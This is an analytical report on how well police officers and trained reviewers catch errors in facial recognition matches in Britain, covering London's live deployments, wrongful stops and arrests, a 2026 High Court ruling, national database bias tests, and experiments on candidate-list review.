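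Sensitivity probably carries over to police work better than the criterion does. An officer with no special training has no obvious reason to be better than a volunteer at telling strangers apart, and street images are usually worse than those in the experiments. The criterion depends on what is at stake. Volunteers lose nothing by answering "different", and Carragher and Hancock's participants leaned that way. Police have more reason to accept a doubtful match, because an identity check can still correct the mistake. This may be why officers in London accepted at least 47% of the false alerts they saw, while Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 25% of the non-mated pairs labelled "same".

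The time limits in the experiment also don't exactly match those an operator faces. Hua and colleagues took the faces away, whereas an operator can usually keep looking at the pictures while the person walks out of reach.

The largest difference is the mix of cases. The researchers fixed the share of mated pairs, usually at half, whereas the share of correct alerts, and with it the value of review, varies from one deployment to the next. The next table shows the results for 100 hypothetical alerts if reviewers performed like Howard and colleagues' volunteers with "same" labels, who accepted 72% of mated pairs and 25% of non-mated ones.

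| Correct alerts out of 100 | Right decisions if officers act on every alert | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 74 |
| 60 | 60 | 73 |
| 90 | 90 | 72 |

At these rates, review leads to more correct decisions than stopping everyone the software flags only if fewer than about 73% of the alerts are correct. This threshold treats missing a suspect and stopping the wrong person as equally bad, but a police force might not. If 90 of 100 alerts were correct, review would cut wrong stops from ten to two or three, but officers would also let about 25 people on the watchlist go.

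## Live facial recognition in regular use, 2023–2026

After trials, the Metropolitan Police began using live facial recognition operationally in early 2020 but rarely deployed it before 2023. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 23 deployments in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. She is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants the force to stop using the technology. The government plans to send 40 more camera vans to town centres across England and Wales.

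The force adopted its current policy in September 2024. Two High Court judges describe it in a ruling on its legality, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The policy forbids an automatic stop after an alert, but sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to adjudication and an assessment of risk. This comes close to writing down the "presumption to intervene" that Fussey and Murray criticised in the London trial. Such a presumption is easier to defend now because far more alerts are correct.

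### Ten false alerts in a year

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces, and deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them.

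The force gives its false alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. The South West Londoner reported that 0.56% of alerts were false in 2025, so 10 to 12 false alerts would mean roughly 2,000 alerts a year.

The court judgment gives a longer series.

| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, rising to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July | One per 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts |
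| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12, of which four led to no contact with the person |

The newest annual figure is also 12. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (April 2026) that there were 12 false alerts "last year". Either there were no more false alerts after 10 October 2025, or he used the figure for part of the year.

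The higher threshold probably accounts for much of the fall since early 2024, as the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test suggests. It cannot account for the earlier improvement, because the threshold was already 0.60 in 2020, when 87.5% of alerts were false according to the South West Londoner. However, that figure comes from a year in which the force deployed the cameras only three times.

The number of false alerts in early 2024 is surprisingly low. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory expected one false alert per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000. London's watchlists were mostly longer than that, yet the force recorded one false alert per 33,435 faces. The higher thresholds applied for only about a quarter of the period, so they can't explain the whole difference. The system may count some people's faces more than once, or the volunteers may have differed from ordinary crowds.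 Some false alerts may also have gone uncounted because the person disappeared before anyone could check.

### What "not stopped" means

Holgate and Farbey describe a false alert as one that matches "an innocent person" to someone on the watchlist. This is slightly imprecise, since a person wanted for one offence can also be wrongly matched to somebody else, as happened in Soho during the trial. In practice, the force's count seems to follow the College of Policing's guidance, which allows an operator to judge an alert false from the pictures, since the count includes four people whom officers never stopped.

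An officer may have looked at the pictures of those four people and rejected the matches, which would be a success for review. But officers may also have lost the person in the crowd or been busy with someone else, and decided later that the match was wrong. Review would then have prevented nothing. Because nobody checked the four people's identities, one of them could have been the person on the watchlist.

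If all four cases were correct rejections, officers caught four of the 12 false alerts (33%). The comparable upper limits were 53% in the London trial and 76% at the Six Nations matches in Cardiff. The lower figure does not show that officers have become worse at identifying false alerts. With only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%, and the few false alerts that pass a threshold of 0.64 are probably more convincing than those in the trial.

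The ethnic imbalance is also based on small numbers, as the force points out, but its claim that the imbalance is not statistically significant is doubtful. If 25% of the people who passed the cameras were Black and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for Black people about one time in 2,400. If 40% were Black, it would happen about one time in 80. This does not prove that the software is less accurate for Black people, because a watchlist with more Black people on it would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. Review did not remove the imbalance, because at least four of the six people whom officers stopped were Black, even if all four they left alone were also Black.

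### Too few mistakes to test the reviewers

An officer who accepted 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, without looking at any of the faces would be right 99.5% of the time. The overall results therefore cannot show whether an officer reviews alerts carefully or trusts the software completely.

Few officers get much practice at rejecting false matches. Holgate and Farbey cite an analysis of 130 deployments by a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. An average deployment scanned about 13,000 people against a watchlist of about 15,500 and correctly identified around nine. At a rate of 12 false alerts in 231 deployments, an officer would see one about every 19 deployments. The force would need nearly 100 false alerts, or about eight years' worth at the 2025 rate, to estimate the share that officers reject to within ten percentage points.

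More sceptical officers could also let more people on the watchlist go. Rejecting just 1% of correct alerts would mean missing about 20 of them each year, while even perfect review could prevent only about ten wrong stops. The force could reasonably decide to check nearly everyone the system flags, but it would then depend heavily on officers ending wrong stops quickly.

Most stops that result in no further action now follow a correct match. For 2025, Garbett counts 1,130 arrests and 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action. Only about 12 alerts were false, so nearly all of the 925 must have been on the watchlist, and better face matching would prevent hardly any of these stops. Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Whether such stops are worthwhile depends on who is on the watchlist. Some have a purpose, because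 the lists include sex offenders and others whose court-imposed conditions officers want to check.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after the system matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. The officers let him go after checking police records about his brother. Thompson also had a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, which confirmed who he was. The South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes and demanded fingerprints even though he had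 shown several identity documents.

The software's mistake is understandable, because brothers can look very alike. The threshold was 0.60 at the time. The current threshold of 0.64 might not have prevented the match, although most brothers would score lower than the identical twins in the laboratory's test.

The officers correctly doubted the match, but they continued the stop, and Thompson had to prove the system wrong. They had a reason to ask for his fingerprints, because fingerprints distinguish two brothers more reliably than a second look at their faces. But his refusal was not evidence that he was the wanted man, since an innocent person may also object to giving fingerprints because of a computer's mistake.

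London's current policy, like the British Transport Police's, lets officers arrest or detain a "non-compliant" person before making further checks if the officers honestly believe they must. If officers treated a refusal to give fingerprints as non-compliance, a wrongly matched person could still be arrested for refusing.

Thompson's experience was much worse than the stops of under five minutes that the force reported for the following year. People who dispute such an account may have little evidence. When Garbett asked whether Londoners could have a record of these stops, the mayor replied that police do not have to make one when they stop and speak to someone.

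Thompson sued, and the force agreed in December 2024 to pay him a settlement. He withdrew his claim about the stop, so no court decided whether the officers had acted lawfully.

### What the High Court decided about discretion

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, went on to challenge the new policy. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras, the problem that had helped Edward Bridges win his appeal in 2020. Holgate and Farbey rejected the claim on 21 April 2026.

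Most deployments take place in a "crime hotspot", an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. Police may use "operational experience" as well as crime data to identify one. The claimants said relying on such experience was too subjective. The judges disagreed because they took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of London, applied to a specific test, rather than one officer's hunch. They also relied on the rules about who can be on a watchlist and the requirement that a senior officer consider whether each deployment is proportionate.

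An expert for the claimants estimated that police could use the cameras across 62% of London, counting only roads and paths. The force put the figure at 7.6%. The judges refused to admit the expert's reports because the size of the area does not show whether officers' decisions are arbitrary, and so cannot settle whether a policy is lawful.

All of this concerned the officers who plan a deployment. The judges summarised the rules for accepting a match, but nobody had asked them to decide whether officers judged faces well or what should happen when a person offers proof of identity. They refused to consider much of Carlo's evidence about what she had seen at deployments, because the case was about the policy's wording, not how officers applied it.

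The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. Page (2026) therefore argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. As a result, the Court of Appeal's view in Bridges that a "human failsafe" is not enough to meet the equality duty still stands.

The judges found only that the force was acting lawfully, and stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology. Rowley nonetheless said the ruling confirmed that the force was "right" as well. Thompson and Carlo both said they would try to challenge the decision, according to LBC.

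### Fixed cameras in Croydon

In October 2025, the force began a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts instead of a van. Staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers waited nearby. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest per 2,700 people, a slightly higher rate than the roughly one per 3,100 across the force's deployments in 2024–25.

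Unlike staff in the Cardiff and London vans, a remote operator cannot look out of the window at the person, so only the officers on the street can notice what the cameras do not show. They can do so only if they treat the match with some doubt and do not take a message from the control room as confirmation. In Romford, officers with handheld devices never rejected a match that the van had accepted.

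Fixed cameras also have advantages for review. Staff can work in a quieter room. Because the cameras stay in one place, the force can learn where people walk next and position officers far enough from the cameras to allow time for a decision. But remote monitoring also makes long shifts easier to arrange, and operators in the early trials got bored during long waits between alerts.

The force planned to extend the scheme to the West End and Soho. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that permanent cameras were due on Oxford Street in December 2026. Christmas crowds there could make it hard for officers to find the right person, as crowds did in nearby Leicester Square in 2018. The High Court did not consider whether permanent cameras changed the legal position because it thought doing so would be speculative.

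### When the officer who takes the picture judges the match

In November 2026, the Metropolitan Police also began a pilot of handheld searches, which it calls operator-initiated facial recognition. Privacy International (2026) reported that the six-month trial had begun, and Big Brother Watch (2026) wrote on 20 November that 100 officers were using the technology on London's streets. An officer photographs someone with a phone, without needing their consent, and the software compares the picture with about one million custody photographs, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026).

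In a live deployment, the software picks someone out of the crowd and an officer can disagree, whereas in a handheld search the officer has already picked the person, presumably often out of suspicion, and then judges whether the software's match is right. If the match fits the suspicion, the officer has little reason to look for differences between the faces. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, a candidate's supposed criminal history made him look more like the robber, which suggests that an officer's suspicion could make a wrong match look right.

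The size of the database also increases the risk of false matches. If the laboratory's false match rate at a threshold of 0.60 rose in proportion to the length of the list, searching one million photographs would give a false match for about one in 60 people who were not among them. This is an illustration, not a forecast for the pilot, because a higher threshold or a clearer picture would lower the rate. A correct match also means less than a live alert, because it shows only that police have held the person in custody before, not that anyone is looking for them now.

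But the officer has a much better chance of catching a mistake than an operator watching a crowd. The officer can compare the photograph with the person's face from several angles, ask for a name and check a document, and does not have to decide within seconds. To keep the review partly independent, the force could have a colleague who does not know the reason for the search compare the two pictures before the officer acts on the match. The pilot is too recent to show how often officers reject a match.

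### Railway stations, Essex and New Orleans

The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at railway stations in London and later announced that it would extend the trial to the Underground (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

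At the Metropolitan Police's rate, the same number of faces would have led to about 160 arrests. The watchlist, the stations or the way officers responded could explain the difference. Even an accurate system finds nobody if no one on its watchlist walks past. One false match also provides almost no evidence of how well the operator rejects errors, because it tests only a single decision.

Essex Police paused its live deployments over possible bias and had its software tested. Such tests can show whether the software performs differently across groups, but not whether officers correct the difference or add to it. Essex would also have to test its officers to find that out, for example by showing them true and false matches for people of different ethnicities and recording which ones they accept.

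The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending live facial recognition alerts straight to officers' phones. City rules required police to send a suspect's picture to trained examiners at a state centre, who would compare the faces before officers received a name. With the phone alerts, the officer receiving one could be the first and only person to judge the match before a stop. London's engagement officers also make this decision on the street, but they work with an operator and a commander at a planned deployment that police must log. Without a log of the alerts that New Orleans officers ignored or rejected, no one can tell from the arrests how many false matches they caught.

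## Database searches by British police, 2025–2026

British police run an estimated 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on the Police National Database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The database holds more than 19 million custody photographs from across the country, so a search can return someone who lives far from the crime and whom local officers have never met. Some forces also search their own custody photographs, including the Metropolitan Police, which revised its rules for these searches in March 2026.

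### How the Metropolitan Police runs a search

An officer requests a search by filling in a form, and a trained user runs the search. Most searches need no senior approval, but an inspector must approve the more sensitive ones, such as those using a picture taken in a hospital or one of someone who appears to be under 16. In Metropolitan Police searches, the unknown person may be a suspect, a missing person, a victim or an important witness.

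Users can search only one permanent collection, the force's custody photographs. The policy does not specify how many candidates a search returns. It provides for an "Unsolved Crime Cache", which would keep pictures from unsuccessful searches and periodically compare them with new custody photographs. This could identify a culprit whom police arrest years later for something else. But if police never arrest the culprit, any candidates from these comparisons would be lookalikes for a reviewer to reject.

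A single user decides whether any candidate is a credible match. The Metropolitan Police's rules for doubtful matches contradict each other. Its policy suggests getting a second opinion before rejecting a match, while its *Data Protection Impact Assessment* says the user should get one before confirming a match. The assessment's rule protects innocent people better, because a wrongly accepted match goes on to a detective. The policy also tells users to list the features that look similar, whereas the assessment says they should include any that undermine the match. A user who followed only the policy could report a similar nose and hairline without mentioning that an ear looks different.

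The detective receives the user's report with a notice stating that the user believes the person "shows good likeness" to the image. The notice requires the detective to investigate thoroughly and to record a reason for taking no further action. It doesn't require a recorded reason for an arrest, although elsewhere the policy requires officers to be able to justify one. The rules also don't require the report to include the candidate's rank or similarity score, or the number of similar faces the user rejected. Without these details, the detective can't tell whether the candidate stood out or was one of a dozen plausible faces.

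Between January and June 2025, the force ran 7,745 searches, and users passed 3,147 matches to detectives, or 41 for every 100 searches. The rate was 22 per 100 in Operation Chassis, an investigation into historical sexual offences, perhaps because the pictures were older. The impact assessment describes several successes, including convictions for a murder at the 2024 Notting Hill Carnival, but it does not give the number of correct matches among the 3,147, so readers cannot work out from it how often matches were wrong.

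The force rates the remaining risk from errors in its algorithm as low, partly because the right person ranked first in every search in the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test. In that test, the right person was always in the database. In at least 59% of the force's own searches in early 2025, the user forwarded no candidates. If the software is as good as the force believes, most of the unknown people in those searches were probably not in the database, in which case every candidate for them was wrong. The test's 100% success rate does not measure how convincing those wrong candidates looked.

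### The test of the national database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software used for the national database, which comes from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory reused its volunteers' photographs and searched about 180,000 images. When the right person was among those images, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

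The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. It counted a false positive whenever the software returned at least one candidate above the threshold. The Home Office published the results in December 2025.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
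| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, women had a higher false positive rate than men (3.8% against 1.5%), mostly because the rate for Black women was very high. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate (5.3% against 3.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

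These percentages don't apply directly to police searches. The national database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every comparison had the same independent risk of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% would rise to about 19%. The volunteers' pictures, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, were also much sharper than most security footage.

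A false positive harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear at the top of the list if the people in the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the top-ranked wrong candidates but only about 7% of the arrests used in the calculation. Black women made up 9% of these candidates and 1% of the arrests. Part of the difference arises because the test database held equal numbers from each group, and so contained more Asian and Black lookalikes than a typical police database would.

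### Fewer suspects or fewer mistakes

Police leaders could have reduced the bias by using a stricter setting. But Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects and successfully lobbied to use the one known to be biased.

The number of suspects returned is a poor measure of what police lose with a stricter threshold, because it includes lookalikes as well as culprits. Suppose police run 100 searches under the laboratory's conditions, and half of the people they are looking for are in the database. At a threshold of 0.70, about 66 searches return someone, but in 16 of them every candidate is wrong. At 0.90, only 46 searches return someone, and all of them include the right person. With the stricter threshold, 20 fewer searches would return someone,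 but police would miss only four more culprits.

The stricter setting would miss more culprits when security footage is poor, because the right person's photograph often gets a lower score. Forces may therefore have had a reasonable objection to the setting, but to support that objection they would have needed to show how many of the suspects it missed were guilty.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

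### The evidence for human review

The government's main reassurance is that people check the possible matches the software finds. According to the *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a "specially trained operator" assesses these matches and passes any they confirm to an investigating officer, who reviews them again.

The laboratory's test provides no evidence that operators' decisions reduce the bias, because that question was "beyond the scope of this evaluation", according to its report. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to assess how effective the safeguards were, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The request was sensible but came after years of searches that relied on those safeguards. The department had meanwhile bought a new algorithm, which it said had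 no statistically significant bias.

Existing research gives little reason to assume that reviewers would remove the bias. A reviewer who rejected the same share of wrong candidates in every group would leave the imbalance unchanged. The investigating officer's check is also not fully independent, because the officer already knows that both the software and a colleague selected the face.

The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards". It added that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". The lack of known cases was weak evidence that nobody had been harmed. If reviewers sent detectives the wrong person's name in one search in 1,000, about 25 people a month would be wrongly identified, and those whom detectives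 ruled out without an arrest might never find out.

### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

In January 2026, a few weeks after the commissioners' statement, Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he says he had never visited. A search of the national database had matched him with security camera footage of the burglar.

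The BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing* dates the arrest to 7 January, while his barristers, in Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, date it to 8 January. Police released him at about 2 a.m., so they may have arrested him on the 7th and released him on the 8th. The BBC says the burglary was 80 miles away and the barristers say 100, which could be the difference between the straight-line and road distances.

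In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Choudhury told Wilding and Booth that the burglar looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Only the curly hair was similar. Choudhury offered the arresting officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but they took him into custody.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said the arrest was based on the "investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match, and that racial profiling had played no part. But the force acknowledged in its reply to Choudhury's complaint that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

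Both statements could be true. Biased software may have put Choudhury on the list, and officers may then have compared the pictures and agreed that they matched. One case cannot show whether the software would have made the same mistake with a white man. But the force's defence also amounts to an admission that the safeguard failed, because officers followed the official process and still chose the wrong person.

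Choudhury said the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him told him they had known he wasn't the suspect once they looked at the footage and his picture. If so, officers from the same force compared pictures of the same two men and reached opposite conclusions. The interviewing officers may have had a better photograph, since police normally take a new one in custody and the database photograph was taken more than four years before the burglary.

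In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), lists the photograph's age, the distance and his client's lack of convictions among the warning signs that police ignored. The distance is weak evidence by itself because burglars travel. A Swansea man, for example, was arrested over burglaries in Cardiff in 2017. Choudhury's work meetings were much stronger evidence, and as in most of the known American cases, police could have checked the alibi without any skill at comparing faces.

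Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out in Portsmouth. They released him without further action but kept the photograph. His second wrongful arrest added another, which increases the chance that the software will match him with a stranger again.

He learned of facial recognition's role only after he complained, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. An officer told him there was no need to raise his case as a lesson for the wider force because facial recognition was already under strategic review. That review would be more useful if it included cases like his. He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. In the month of his arrest, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers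 had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match and held for 13 hours.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO began auditing police use of facial recognition before it knew about the bias in the national database. It published its findings on South Wales and Gwent in August 2025 and warned that they did not give "the green light to all police forces" (ICO, 2025).

By August 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces fully or partly accepted all of them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the audits found forces complied with data protection law less consistently in database searches than in live deployments. The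 ICO called for better training, clear responsibility among senior officers, and records of what personal information forces use. It also told forces to check the accuracy of their systems and reduce the risk of bias.

Database searches may get less attention than live facial recognition because they are less visible. A live deployment involves a van, a commander and a public notice, while a search needs only a trained user and a computer. Leicestershire Police had used retrospective searches for a decade and never deployed live cameras, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) and Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The ICO still recommended that the force's facial recognition policy cover its searches of the national database.

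Training was another weakness in Leicestershire. The recommendation was to give technical training to staff in data protection and privacy roles. This would help them question how the force uses the software, but it would not help the people reviewing candidates tell faces apart.

None of the audits measured how accurately reviewers judge faces. An auditor can confirm that a user completed the training and filled in the report, but a complete report can still name the wrong person. Metropolitan Police detectives must now record why they take no further action on a match, so the force could count how often the reason was that the user had picked the wrong person. It would also need to slip test searches with known answers into users' ordinary work to find the mistakes that detectives missed and the culprits whom users wrongly rejected.

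## Reviewing the errors of more accurate software, 2015–2026

The Home Office's technical fix for the bias in its national database was a new algorithm. More accurate software makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to catch. The software in the London trial twice matched a man with a woman, an error officers could reject at a glance. A better algorithm rarely makes that kind of mistake, and the strangers it does wrongly match tend to look alike to people too.

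A stricter threshold has a similar effect, because it removes the weakest resemblances first. A larger database does too, because it is more likely to contain a close lookalike of the culprit. A search that always returns a list will show that lookalike to the reviewer even if the culprit isn't in the database. While preparing their line-ups, Argueta and colleagues measured the average similarity between the culprit and the closest stranger on a scale where 1 means identical. It was 0.18 in a database of 500 photographs, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000. They also cite research in which larger databases raised the scores of wrong candidates but hardly changed those of the right ones, so the right face stood out less.

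Experiments since 2015 suggest that people and software confuse some of the same faces. This overlap appears to make review harder, but not useless.

### Passport officers and an older algorithm

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists produced by software from Cognitec, which also supplied the software for Britain's national database. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the order so that participants could not use a face's position as a clue. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say he or she was absent.

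In a first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists and got 45% right for adults, 41% for teenagers and young adults, and 39% for children. A second experiment compared untrained people with two groups from the passport office, review staff and facial examiners. The review staff had a little training and checked such lists about 60 times a day, among many other tasks. The facial examiners had much more training and investigated suspected fraud. Everyone had up to 18 seconds per list.

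| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%. The comparison is a little unfair to the review staff, because that person would never have caught a fraud, but it shows how often the staff picked the wrong face.

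Among both review staff and examiners, those with more years in the job were no more accurate. Individual passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on lists like these. Testing also seems a better way than experience for police forces to choose staff.

The examiners were better mainly at not choosing the wrong person. They correctly rejected lists without the applicant about 25 percentage points more often than the untrained group. When the applicant was on the list, they picked someone else about 20 points less often, but they were just as likely to say wrongly that the applicant was absent. This skill is valuable to police because picking the wrong face can send a detective after an innocent person. But the examiners still got almost a third of the lists wrong. There were only seven examiners, and the 95% confidence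 interval for their lead over the review staff runs from about 7 to 35 points.

Professionals also did well on a later test of face pairs, described in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018). Their average error rate was below 10%, while students averaged more than 30%. Nine of the 87 professionals got the maximum score.

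Part of the difficulty in the passport experiments came from ageing, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were almost ten years apart on average. Ageing can explain why people failed to recognise an applicant who was on the list, but not why they chose somebody when the applicant was absent. White and colleagues think they did so because the software had selected lookalikes. In an earlier experiment, where researchers put together lists of ten young men by hand, the error rate was only 30%.

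This could also explain why White and colleagues' participants were slightly more accurate when the applicant was not white (52% against 48%), even though people usually find faces of their own ethnicity easier. About three quarters of Australian passport holders were white, so the software had many more white faces from which to pick a close lookalike. White and colleagues had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility. If it is right, reviewers will find the lists hardest for whichever group has the most photographs in the database. In a police database, that could be a group that officers arrest disproportionately often.

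Halving the software's benchmark score, as White and colleagues also suggest, is too simple a way to estimate how well it works with a human reviewer. The benchmark measures how often the right person appears on the list, whereas half the lists in the experiment did not contain that person. The result would change with that share. By one estimate, only about one passport application in 400 was fraudulent.

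### Longer lists

Eight candidates is a short list by police standards. In an affidavit published by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2019), Clare Garvie wrote that police lists may contain a few hundred faces and that New York's system returned 200 or more.

In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested how the length of a candidate list affected inexperienced people and experienced reviewers. According to Argueta and colleagues, the experienced group were Australian government employees who worked as face examiners, and their lists had 10, 50 or 100 faces. With 100 faces, both groups chose more wrong people, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less confident. When the culprit is already on a shorter list, adding faces only gives the reviewer more people to confuse with him.

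A long list may include a culprit whom the software ranked low. This mattered in South Wales, where operators once accepted a candidate in 197th place. It matters much less with a clear picture and current software. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* puts the success rate of the leading 2023 algorithms at 99.9% for searches of mugshots of 12 million people. With pictures of that quality, a list of ten would leave out hardly any culprits. Choosing the length of the list is harder when the picture is blurred, because the culprit may be further down and the reviewer is also less able to recognise him.

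Heyer and colleagues found that people settled their correct answers quickly. If they did not find a match at first, they kept looking and tended to guess. Naser and colleagues found a similar pattern with lists of 50 candidates, the number that the Italian police system always returns from a database of more than ten million images. Participants could put any candidate next to the face they were looking for, and those who did this more often chose more innocent people. The correlation was weak (0.22), and people probably look again when they are unsure, so it does not show that careful comparison causes mistakes or that hurrying reviewers would help. But a supervisor could reasonably be more suspicious of a match that took a long search to find, as when the South Wales operators kept lowering the threshold until someone plausible appeared.

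When the right person was not in the list, participants in Naser and colleagues' study chose an innocent face 28% to 41% of the time, depending on the layout. The lists used only 500 faces in total, some generated by AI, so a search of ten million real photographs would probably return closer lookalikes.

### Lists from newer algorithms

Clothier, Michalski and colleagues compared candidate lists from older and newer software in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (2024). According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, reviewers using the newer software's lists found the right person less often when that person was on the list, and rejected the whole list less often when the person was absent.

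Better software can make up for some of reviewers' failures to recognise the culprit by including him on more lists. The Cognitec algorithm in the passport experiments put the right person in its top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. If reviewers recognised him on 60% of those lists, police would find him in 54% of searches. If newer software put him on nearly every list, reviewers' success rate could fall to about 54% before police found fewer culprits.

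When the culprit isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, and a better algorithm only makes the faces more convincing. Police can avoid this by setting a threshold, so that a search returns nobody if no face scores high enough. In the test of Britain's national database, a threshold of 0.90 removed every wrong candidate and still found the right person 92% of the time.

Even the best software leaves some cases that a score threshold cannot settle. The American standards institute NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first, but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. It concluded that a person had to decide these cases. But ageing, injuries and poor pictures caused most of the software's remaining misses, and people also struggle with old or poor photographs. Human decisions may therefore be least reliable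 in the cases that most need them.

### Four algorithms at three levels of strictness

In 2026, Edakoth and colleagues published the most direct test of how the strictness of the match threshold affects reviewers. They had four commercial algorithms compare 2,290 good photographs of 2,087 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave four false match rates, from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. It differs from the false alert rate, which is measured per person passing a camera, because each passer-by is compared with everyone on the watchlist.

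The thresholds divided the software's mistakes into three intervals. Pairs in the loosest interval passed the threshold for one in 1,000 but not the one for one in 10,000. The strictest interval ran from one in 100,000 to one in a million. For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each interval, after excluding twins and repeat appearances by the same person. They also chose three mated pairs per algorithm that had only just passed the strictest threshold.

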